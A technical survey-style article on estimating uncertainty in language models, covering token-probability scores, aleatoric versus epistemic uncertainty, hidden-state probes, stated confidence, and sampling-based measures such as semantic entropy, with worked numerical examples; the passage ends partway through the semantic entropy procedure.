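# Uncertainty estimation for language models and its use in decoding and reinforcement learning

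## What a language model can be uncertain about

Uncertainty estimation for language models assigns each of a model's answers a number, called an uncertainty estimate, that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. A confidence score is the reverse and should be high when the answer is likely to be right. Such estimates are needed because a language model produces false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell from the prose which are false. A program with a usable estimate can withhold a doubtful answer, check it against a document, ask the user what they meant, or use more computation on the problem. Researchers also use these estimates in decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text, and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs.

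### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary as the next one. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the question "What is the capital of Scotland?" A model might give "The" a probability of 0.50 as the first token of the answer, "Edinburgh" 0.25, "It" 0.20 and "Glasgow" 0.05 (these figures are invented, and each word counts as one token). The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer ends.

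The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny as the answer gets longer, so software usually works with natural logarithms. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that a log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1, and that any lower probability has a negative log-probability. "The" in the example has a log-probability of −0.69.

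Token entropy summarizes the distribution in one number, the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example it is 1.16 nats, a little below the 1.39 that four equally likely tokens would give.

How the software picks is a separate matter from what the model computed:

- Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token, here "The", every time.
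- Temperature sampling draws at random after raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 "The" rises to 0.70 and "Glasgow" falls below 0.01; at T = 2 they stand at 0.38 and 0.12.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest tokens. With k = 2 that leaves "The" at 0.67 and "Edinburgh" at 0.33.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach p. With p = 0.9 it keeps three tokens and drops "Glasgow".

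Anyone measuring uncertainty needs to know the decoding settings. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature in effect means using a different language model, so agreement among ten answers at T = 0.5 is not comparable with agreement among ten at T = 1. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time (small computing differences aside), however flat the probabilities are, so the repetition is not evidence that the model is certain. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore separate token-level uncertainty, which is the shape of the next-token distribution, from decoding uncertainty, which is the variation added by choosing tokens from it. They also include two earlier sources of uncertainty: the wording of the prompt, and the parameters (the numbers inside the network, also called weights), which another plausible training run would have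 set differently.

### Wording, meaning and truth

In the Scottish example, the model is quite uncertain about the first token but nearly certain about the answer. Suppose that answers beginning with "The", "It" and "Edinburgh" all name Edinburgh. Then Edinburgh has probability 0.95 and Glasgow 0.05, so the entropy over meanings is 0.20 nats, compared with 1.16 nats over first tokens. Most of the first-token entropy comes from the choice between phrasings of the same answer, such as "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh".

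If a badly trained model swapped the two cities and gave Glasgow the 0.95, both entropies would stay the same, but the answer would be false. No calculation on the probabilities alone can tell these two models apart, because correctness depends on facts about Scotland as well as on the model. An uncertainty estimate is therefore at best evidence about correctness. The strength of that evidence depends on how often spread-out distributions coincide with wrong answers, which must be measured for each model and task.

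*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both gaps with a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On an opinion question, the model's token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the sampled answers all took the same stance. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers agreed with one another but were wrong. Comparing those answers would not have revealed any uncertainty, but the model's hidden state (the list of numbers passed from layer to layer) lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

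Measuring uncertainty over meanings rather than wordings requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Liang and colleagues note that "10 cents" and "$0.10" share no words, so the usual rule is to group two answers together if a second model classifies each as implying the other. Semantic entropy, a widely used estimate, relies on such a grouping. The right rule depends on the purpose, since "Edinborough" can count as Edinburgh in a geography quiz but not in a spelling test.

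### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

Statisticians have long sorted uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data itself, and no further information can remove it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training will improve on a forecast of 50 percent. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Developers can use this distinction to decide where to spend money on more training.

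The standard mathematics imagines many settings of the parameters θ, all plausible given the training data, and splits the entropy of an answer y to a question x into two terms:

H[y | x] = E_θ[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y; θ | x]

The aleatoric part is E_θ[H], the answer's entropy under each parameter setting, averaged over settings. The epistemic part is the mutual information I between answer and parameters, which grows as the settings disagree more. For example, suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally plausible settings. If "yes" has a probability of 0.5 under both, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If "yes" has a probability of 1 under one setting and 0 under the other, the average forecast is still 0.5 and the total still 0.69 nats, but all of it is epistemic.

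A deployed language model has only one set of weights, and retraining it many times is infeasible. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes the mutual information as having no tractable estimator at this scale and uses a variance-based approximation instead.

Better computers would not settle what aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean, however. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other on the split case above, with one setting at 0 and one at 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the plausible settings, it is at its maximum. If it means how many settings remain plausible, it is close to zero, since only two are left. A third definition, distance from the training data, gives no value unless we know where that data lies. The two kinds of uncertainty are also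 hard to separate in practice. The paper cites experiments on image classifiers in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

In conversation, the same uncertainty can be classed as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on whether the model can ask for clarification. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and does not name a country. Given only that question, the uncertainty is aleatoric because it cannot be reduced, but if the chatbot can ask which country the user means, it is reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the terms useful in training and in deciding which data to collect next, but they ask anyone who uses them to state which definition they mean and for what purpose. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction, partly because researchers compute the underlying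 probabilities the same way for both.

Uncertainty is harder to interpret for generated text than for a coin toss because several different answers can all be right. Asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, a model may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and lizards. If there are N equally likely valid answers, each has probability 1/N, and a score based on the answer's negative log-probability gives ln N nats of uncertainty even though any of those answers would be correct. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classifies this variation as aleatoric uncertainty, together with ambiguous questions. That is defensible in theory, but it groups cases where the system should just answer with cases where it should ask what the user meant.

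*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), from a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, classifies uncertainty by what would remedy it. The paper introduces 539 triplets of matched questions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer without clarification. The researchers ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models and measured how well each method's scores ranked good responses above bad ones, with 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Averaged over the models, every method did best when missing knowledge was the only problem. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 in that case, 0.429 on the questions with several valid answers, and 0.444 on a mixture of clear and vague questions. Stated confidence, where the model reports in words or numbers how sure it is,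 scored 0.611, 0.262 and 0.422 respectively.

Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers, which makes correct responses look like errors. The scores are too low for vague questions, because the models almost never asked for clarification and instead settled on one reading and answered it consistently. These patterns hold on average, but for Qwen-2.5-14b, 7 of the 16 methods performed slightly better with several valid answers. The questions were also all short, factual and in English. Still, a score that ranks answers well on a trivia benchmark with one right answer per question will probably do worse on the questions that real users type.

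Even the ambiguity of a question depends on the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that knows both films has a reason to ask which one the user means. A model that knows only one has no alternative to offer, so a lack of knowledge can make an ambiguous question look clear. In the paper's terms, a question's world ambiguity is the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity is the number of those answers a given model can produce. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, larger models produced more of the valid answers, but even the best model fell well short of the full set.

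Some evidence suggests that software can identify the causes of a model's uncertainty from its answers. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model reads several sampled answers to a question and judges whether the uncertainty comes from ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. When the researchers clarified the questions labelled ambiguous, the uncertainty dropped sharply, as expected if the labels were right. The method requires extra samples and a second model, and it produces a diagnosis to accompany the uncertainty score.

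### What the user of a model can observe

Which of these signals a method can use depends on what the provider returns.

| Access | Signals |
|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence; agreement among repeated answers; changes in the answer when the prompt changes |
| Text and token probabilities | The same, plus the probability of the answer and the token entropy at each position |
| Open weights | The same, plus hidden states and gradients; the option of retraining the model or comparing several versions of it |

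Ou and colleagues call methods that need only the text black-box and all the others white-box. White-box signals are finer, but commercial providers are making them harder to get. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why log-probabilities had disappeared and was told that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them, by design. OpenAI's interface is less consistent. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, yet they got some back from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the calls they posted switch reasoning off. Requests for several alternative tokens per position often failed. This makes token entropy hard to estimate, because it depends on the whole distribution and even a sum over the top few tokens is too low.

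Users are also losing control over sampling. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value a user sends. Users can still ask the same question ten times and compare the answers, but they cannot set how random the answers are. A change by the provider could shift an uncertainty score even if the model's knowledge stayed the same. Uncertainty methods for commercial models should therefore work from text alone or have a fallback that does.

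### Rewards and one step of training

In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output for any prompt. A reward is a number that scores an output. Training adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more probable.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distinguish two common sources of reward. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers collect human judgments on pairs of outputs and train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output people would prefer. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the program against its tests. Training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The company DeepSeek used RLVR to produce long reasoning traces, the text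 a model writes while working towards a final answer, without any worked examples to imitate.

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against other outputs for the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four solutions to one problem and the check gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the tokens of the first and fourth solutions more probable and those of the second and third less probable. If only the first solution had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly.

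Uncertainty estimates could help with two limitations of this step. When the four answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

The first step is to obtain a confidence score from one answer or several. The next is to test the score for calibration (answers given 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time) and discrimination (right answers should score higher than wrong ones). It makes sense to use the score only after these tests, either at inference, while the model is answering, to choose which reasoning to keep, extend or stop, or in training, as part of the reward. The last step is comparison with people, which covers the questions they disagree on and how they interpret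 a model's expressed confidence.

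## Scoring a single answer

Some confidence scores need only one answer. They use the probabilities the model assigned while writing it, the model's hidden states, or the model's reply when asked how sure it is. These scores take far less compute than generating five or ten answers to the same question and comparing them. However, one answer does not directly show what else the model might have written, which causes some of the failures described below.

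### Token probabilities

Suppose an answer has N tokens. Let p_t be the probability the model gave to the t-th token it wrote, given everything before it. Let P_t(j) be the probability of the j-th most likely token at that position, and let V be the vocabulary size.

| Score | Formula | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N | more certain |
| Length-normalised probability | (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N) | more certain |
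| Perplexity | exp(−(1/N) Σ_t ln p_t) | less certain |
| Mean token entropy | (1/N) Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_j P_t(j) ln P_t(j) | less certain |
| Top-k entropy at position t | −Σ_j q_t(j) ln q_t(j) over the k likeliest tokens, where q_t(j) is P_t(j) divided by the sum of those k probabilities | less certain |
| Token confidence at position t | −(1/k) Σ_j ln P_t(j) over the k likeliest tokens | more certain |
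| Self-certainty | −(1/(N·V)) Σ_t Σ_j ln(V·P_t(j)) over the whole vocabulary | more certain |

The first three scores use only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. Sequence probability is the product of these probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and twelve give 0.28. Length normalisation takes the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases, and perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean, 1.11.

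Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. For example, a ten-token sentence might have nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and a tenth, the name of a city, with 0.30. Its length-normalised probability is 0.88, which suggests a reliable answer, while its sequence probability is only 0.27 because of the doubtful name.

The other four scores also use the tokens the model could have written. In this example the vocabulary has only four tokens, so k and V are both 4:

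| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Token confidence | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 3.46 | 2.08 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.02 | 5.18 | 3.80 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.70 | 4.95 | 3.57 |

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use token confidence to select reasoning traces in *Deep Think with Confidence*. Token confidence rises when the unlikely tokens become less likely, because the formula gives all k tokens the same weight and the negative logarithm of a small probability is large. In the second row, the favourite contributes only 0.03 to the sum before division by four, while each of the other tokens contributes 4.61. If their probabilities fall from 0.01 to 0.001, each contributes 6.91, and the score rises from 3.46 to 5.18, although the favourite's probability rises by less than three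 percentage points.

Entropy weights each logarithm by the token's own probability, so it depends mostly on the likely tokens. In the last row, the model is evenly split between two tokens. Entropy correctly ranks this as much less certain than the 0.97 case, but token confidence ranks it as more certain because the other two tokens are almost impossible. A model can therefore get a high confidence score when it is split between two cities, if it gives everything else almost no probability.

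Self-certainty has the same property. It measures how far the model's distribution is from uniform, and is defined as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the uniform distribution from the model's, averaged over the tokens of the output. When k covers the whole vocabulary, token confidence equals self-certainty at that position plus ln V, so the last two columns of the table always differ by 1.39. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the full-vocabulary version. Fu and colleagues also use the name self-certainty for average token confidence over only the top k tokens, so values from the two papers are not comparable.

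Top-k entropy is useful when an interface returns only a few alternatives per position. For the 0.97 distribution with k = 2, it is 0.06, while the full entropy is 0.17. Without the rescaling step, the top-k entropy is 0.08. Anyone who publishes a top-k entropy should therefore state k and whether they rescaled.

### When token scores mislead

Length can influence a score even after averaging. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examined one of Fu and colleagues' scores for reasoning traces, which averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrote 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems. Mallappa calculated the score's AUROC, which is how often a correct trace scored above a wrong one for the same problem. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

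On competition problems, the confidence score reached 0.585, but preferring the shorter trace reached 0.715. On grade-school problems, the two were nearly equal, at 0.625 and 0.636. When Mallappa subtracted the part of the confidence score that the logarithm of the length predicts, the remainder scored 0.486 and 0.520, close to chance.

Much of this effect comes from taking the minimum over a longer trace. Token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace has more chances to pass through a low stretch. Within individual competition traces, the confidence of the lowest window fell by 0.74 as the trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes the drift but keeps the values.

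The study covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 127 of the problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Larger models may behave differently. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-certainty was less biased towards long outputs than perplexity or entropy. In any case, it is easy to rank the same answers by length, and a score that does no better than that ranking is suspect.

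High entropy on words that do not matter, such as the opening word in the Edinburgh example, is another warning sign. Something similar happens in reasoning traces at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Fu and colleagues treat sharp drops in confidence around such words as a source of later errors. Mallappa found that confidence on the competition problems fell by about 1.3 standard deviations at these words and recovered within about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, so a single dip is weak evidence of a mistake. Incorrect traces did contain slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 in correct ones.

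Scoring only the tokens of the final answer could avoid both problems. With a reasoning model, however, this score often measures how strongly the preceding text implies the answer. If the trace ends with "so the capital must be Glasgow", the next mention of Glasgow will have a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Models often settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) interrupted five models as they reasoned to see when the answer they gave first matched their final one, and found that 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens came after that point. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a single sentence usually moved a model from no clear preference to its final answer. One Gemma 4 model often reached that sentence after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

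*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of reasoning on answer probabilities in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It had a model reason and answer again over several rounds on 200 problems, with its earlier work in view. After one round, the log-probability of the answer rose almost to zero, meaning near-certainty, but accuracy did not improve. On another dataset, predicted answers had higher final probabilities when the reasoning mentioned them more often, even when they were wrong.

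The mathematics explains why this happens. The probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over the reasoning r that the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

The probability of the final answer tokens is only p(a | x, r), where r is the one trace the model wrote. Suppose six traces in ten lead to A and four to B, and each gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. The answer looks almost certain whichever trace is sampled, although the model's probability for A, averaged over traces, is only about 0.6. Estimating that average requires more traces. When only one is available, it is sensible to have the model judge the answer in a separate prompt that leaves out the reasoning.

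### Training a probe on hidden states

Because a model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, Liang and colleagues infer that the hidden states carry at least as much information about correctness as the probabilities do. Experiments are needed to determine whether a simple program can extract that information.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a hidden state h and returns a probability that the answer is right:

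P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. With an invented hidden state of two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), weights (1.2, −0.8) and b = −0.1, the sum is 1.3 and the probe returns 0.79. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, let the model answer them, and save its hidden states.
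2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit one probe per layer by logistic regression, and use a separate set of questions to pick the layer whose probe ranks answers best.
4. Test that probe on questions it has not seen.

*LUMOS* (2026) follows this recipe but pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. This balances the labels, but it also means the probe scores some answers that the model did not write. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of each answer.

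*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for probes on seven question-answering datasets. Plain hidden states were hard to beat on familiar data, and a useful probe needed only about 128 to 256 labelled answers. Label quality mattered more than probe complexity. Labels from a second language model that judged meaning produced better probes than labels based on word overlap with a reference answer, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong.

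A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly before the model writes anything. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained probes to separate questions a model knew from those it got wrong in all eight attempts. The probes used only the hidden state before the first answer token, and their AUROC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. The test left out questions the model sometimes gets right, which are presumably harder to classify. For programming, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests. AUROC was 0.881 over 444 tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

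A probe might achieve these figures by learning which questions are hard in general rather than what this model knows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with classifiers given only features of the prompt, including its difficulty category. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper argues that hidden states must encode whether a model will refuse or invent an answer, but need not encode whether the answer is correct.

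Hidden states have also shown modest or no gains over visible outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used output-based scores, which raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 and 0.060 for its two models. The gains were only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task that asked whether identifiers existed in a database, where the output-based detector was already near the maximum. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier with ten simple features of the answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes in ordinary text generation. The paper also found that crude automatic labels can create an apparent signal that persists on new data. Anyone who builds a probe should therefore train the same classifier on the question and answer text alone, and check a sample of the labels by hand.

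### Probes on new tasks

A deployed probe will meet questions unlike those in its training set. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to see how well they cope. They measured how much discarding the least certain answers first improves the quality of those that remain, with 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random one. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe on a middle layer:

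| Training data for the probe | Probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Sequence probability, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mixture of other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
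| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every row. On short answers, the probe beats sequence probability only when its training data match the test data. Only one of eleven probe designs, tested on two language models, beat sequence probability on unfamiliar data, and it did so only in the mildest test, scoring 0.59 against 0.57. On long answers, every method scored close to chance once the data changed. Part of that drop depends on how the researchers judged correctness. When a language model was the judge, the long-answer probe still scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on new data.

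The hidden states still contain the information after such a shift, since a new probe trained on the new data works well, but their relation to correctness changes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar, earlier finding by Orgad and colleagues, whose probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on different ones. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia questions also worked on other datasets, but it was near chance on grade-school arithmetic, however much trivia it had been trained on.

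Some probes transfer better. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a small non-linear probe trained on grade-school mathematics did almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) moved probes between programming benchmarks with a generally moderate loss in performance. Both papers tested transfer only within one kind of task. Even then, transfer can fail, as it did for Stacey and colleagues, whose probe fell to 0.26 when trained on a single other dataset for the same task.

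In their experiments, probes on a middle layer averaged 0.27 on unfamiliar data, against 0.06 for the last layer. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer gave 0.27, against 0.20 for using only the final token. On familiar data these differences shrank to 0.06 and 0.01, so a developer who tests only on familiar data could easily pick the worse design. The evidence on whether to use a linear or a more complex probe is mixed. Srey and colleagues found linear probes more stable on new data, while Stacey and colleagues found that they can be much less robust, depending on how one trains them.

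A system can also adjust how much it relies on each method for different questions. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each new answer was from the probe's training data and relied more on sequence probability as the distance grew. For short answers from Llama, this approach scored 0.66 on data similar to the training data and at least 0.57 on other data. It did not help with long answers.

### Asking the model

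The third approach is to ask the model to judge its own answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a way to do this called P(True). A second prompt shows the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.63 and B 0.27, P(True) is 0.70. Armstrong and colleagues summarise the 2022 result as partial calibration.

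Unlike sequence probability, P(True) depends on a single token, so it does not automatically fall as answers get longer, and different wordings of the same answer do not compete for probability. Computing it requires token probabilities, but a user without them can estimate it by repeating the question and counting how often the model picks A. The method also works on unfinished reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) shows a model part of its own reasoning and has it output A if that path will lead to a correct answer and B if not.

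Stated confidence does not require token probabilities, because the model writes the number as text. It is sometimes also called P(True), as in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026). In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to put its confidence into words when answering arithmetic questions. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that this training was often unnecessary. For chat models that had learned from human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stated number was usually better calibrated than the token probabilities.

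Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, explain why token probabilities can be poor measures of confidence. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated before it is trained on human feedback, but that training rewards preferred outputs and gives the model no incentive to keep its probabilities accurate. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found problems with stated confidence too. Most stated values lay between 80 and 100 percent, often in multiples of five, and they separated right from wrong answers only modestly better than chance.

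Reasoning models still have this problem. Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets, and found that stated confidence was typically above 85 percent even for wrong answers. They tried four prompts, which asked for just an answer and a confidence, for step-by-step reasoning, for a confidence at each step, or for the five best guesses with a confidence for each. The choice of prompt made little difference, probably because these models already reason without being told to.

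More reasoning helped calibration when it also improved the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8 percent and cut calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 5.5 percent. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy barely improved and calibration error grew. Extra reasoning also made the models more confident in their wrong answers to questions they missed at every effort level. On those questions, calibration error rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

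Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session of the same model, asked it to find flaws, and had it state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. Asking the model to look for flaws worked better than neutrally asking it to reconsider. On the hardest questions, hiding the first confidence value from the second session also helped.

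Overconfidence also varies across questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they stated 88 percent confidence on average but answered 79 percent of questions correctly. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions, but most were underconfident on easy science questions. Their stated confidence did not fall enough as questions got harder.

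The researchers isolated this effect by asking each model to predict a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2 percent on average, but the true figure was 9.6 percent. Across all margins, the five reasoning models were close to calibrated, with 53.5 percent confidence and a 54.2 percent success rate. The six chat models were overconfident, with 66.5 percent confidence and a 52.8 percent success rate. Mei and colleagues' results suggest that the reasoning models' good calibration does not extend to obscure facts, where the wording of a question gives fewer clues to its difficulty.

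The clearest sign that stated confidence is failing is that a model keeps giving the same few numbers. In the life-expectancy test, chat models gave rounded values 91 percent of the time and reasoning models 61 percent, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 18 percent of the time. A model that states 95 percent for every answer and is right 95 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Plotting the stated values separately for right and wrong answers makes this problem visible.

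Training for calibration, which a later section covers, does not necessarily spread out the confidence values. On programming tasks, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained this way still used a few values for both right and wrong answers. To reduce bunching, the percentage prompt in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* asks for fine-grained scores such as 87 or 23. A model can produce varied numbers that are unrelated to correctness, so it helps to check whether the extra digits improve the ranking.

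### Choosing a method by access

| Access | Reasonable first choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, ideally from a fresh session that looks for flaws | Whether right and wrong answers get the same few values |
| Text and token probabilities | Sequence probability for short direct answers; P(True) for longer answers or after reasoning | Whether answer length ranks the answers equally well |
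| Open weights, labelled answers from the same task | Linear probe on a middle layer, averaged over the answer | Whether a classifier on the text alone does as well |
| Open weights, no labels for the task | Sequence probability for short answers | Whether a few hand-checked answers support the ranking |

Answers already marked right or wrong can improve confidence estimates even when a provider returns only text. Mbacke and colleagues point out that anyone who tests a score before using it already has some. Their method finds the past questions most similar to a new one and checks how often the model got them right. A small classifier then combines that record with the model's stated confidence, or any other available score, into a new probability. If a model states 90 percent confidence but got only four of the ten most similar questions right, the classifier can learn to lower the estimate.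 The combined estimate consistently beat the original scores, although the best type of classifier varied by task.

Probes may also be possible for closed models. Srey and colleagues passed one model's text through a second, open model and read the second model's hidden states. Their results suggest that the scoring model can have a different architecture from the model that wrote the answer.

Long factual texts are hard to score at every level of access, because a single score cannot show which sentence is wrong. Srey and colleagues therefore had a language model split each text into individual claims and scored each claim separately. Probes trained only on short questions did this about as well as methods that need five samples, but both came close to chance in several subject areas.

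## Measuring disagreement among several sampled answers

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to ask a model the same question several times and count how often each answer appears. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, naming Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The agreement score is the fraction of answers that match the most common one, here 0.6. Computing it requires only the text of the answers, so it works with any model whose answers vary from run to run. A later section covers majority voting, which returns the most common answer as the final one.

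Counting works well when a program can match answers exactly, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters. It fails on sentences, because "It's Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" are different strings. Ten answers with different wordings each get a share of 0.1, even if they all name the same city. The top answer's share also ignores how the remaining answers divide. It is 0.6 whether ten answers split 6, 3 and 1 or 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, although the second set contains more rival answers.

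Averaging the similarity of every pair of answers measures their agreement without requiring them to match exactly. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, measured similarity in two ways. One compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The other uses an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The entailment model can detect contradictions that embeddings miss, such as when two sentences differ only in the name of a city.

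### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample M answers to the question, and save their probabilities if the provider returns them.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, using an entailment model in both directions. If each answer implies the other, add the new one to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
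3. Give each group c a probability p(c), either by adding up the probabilities of the different answers in it or by taking its share of the M answers.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

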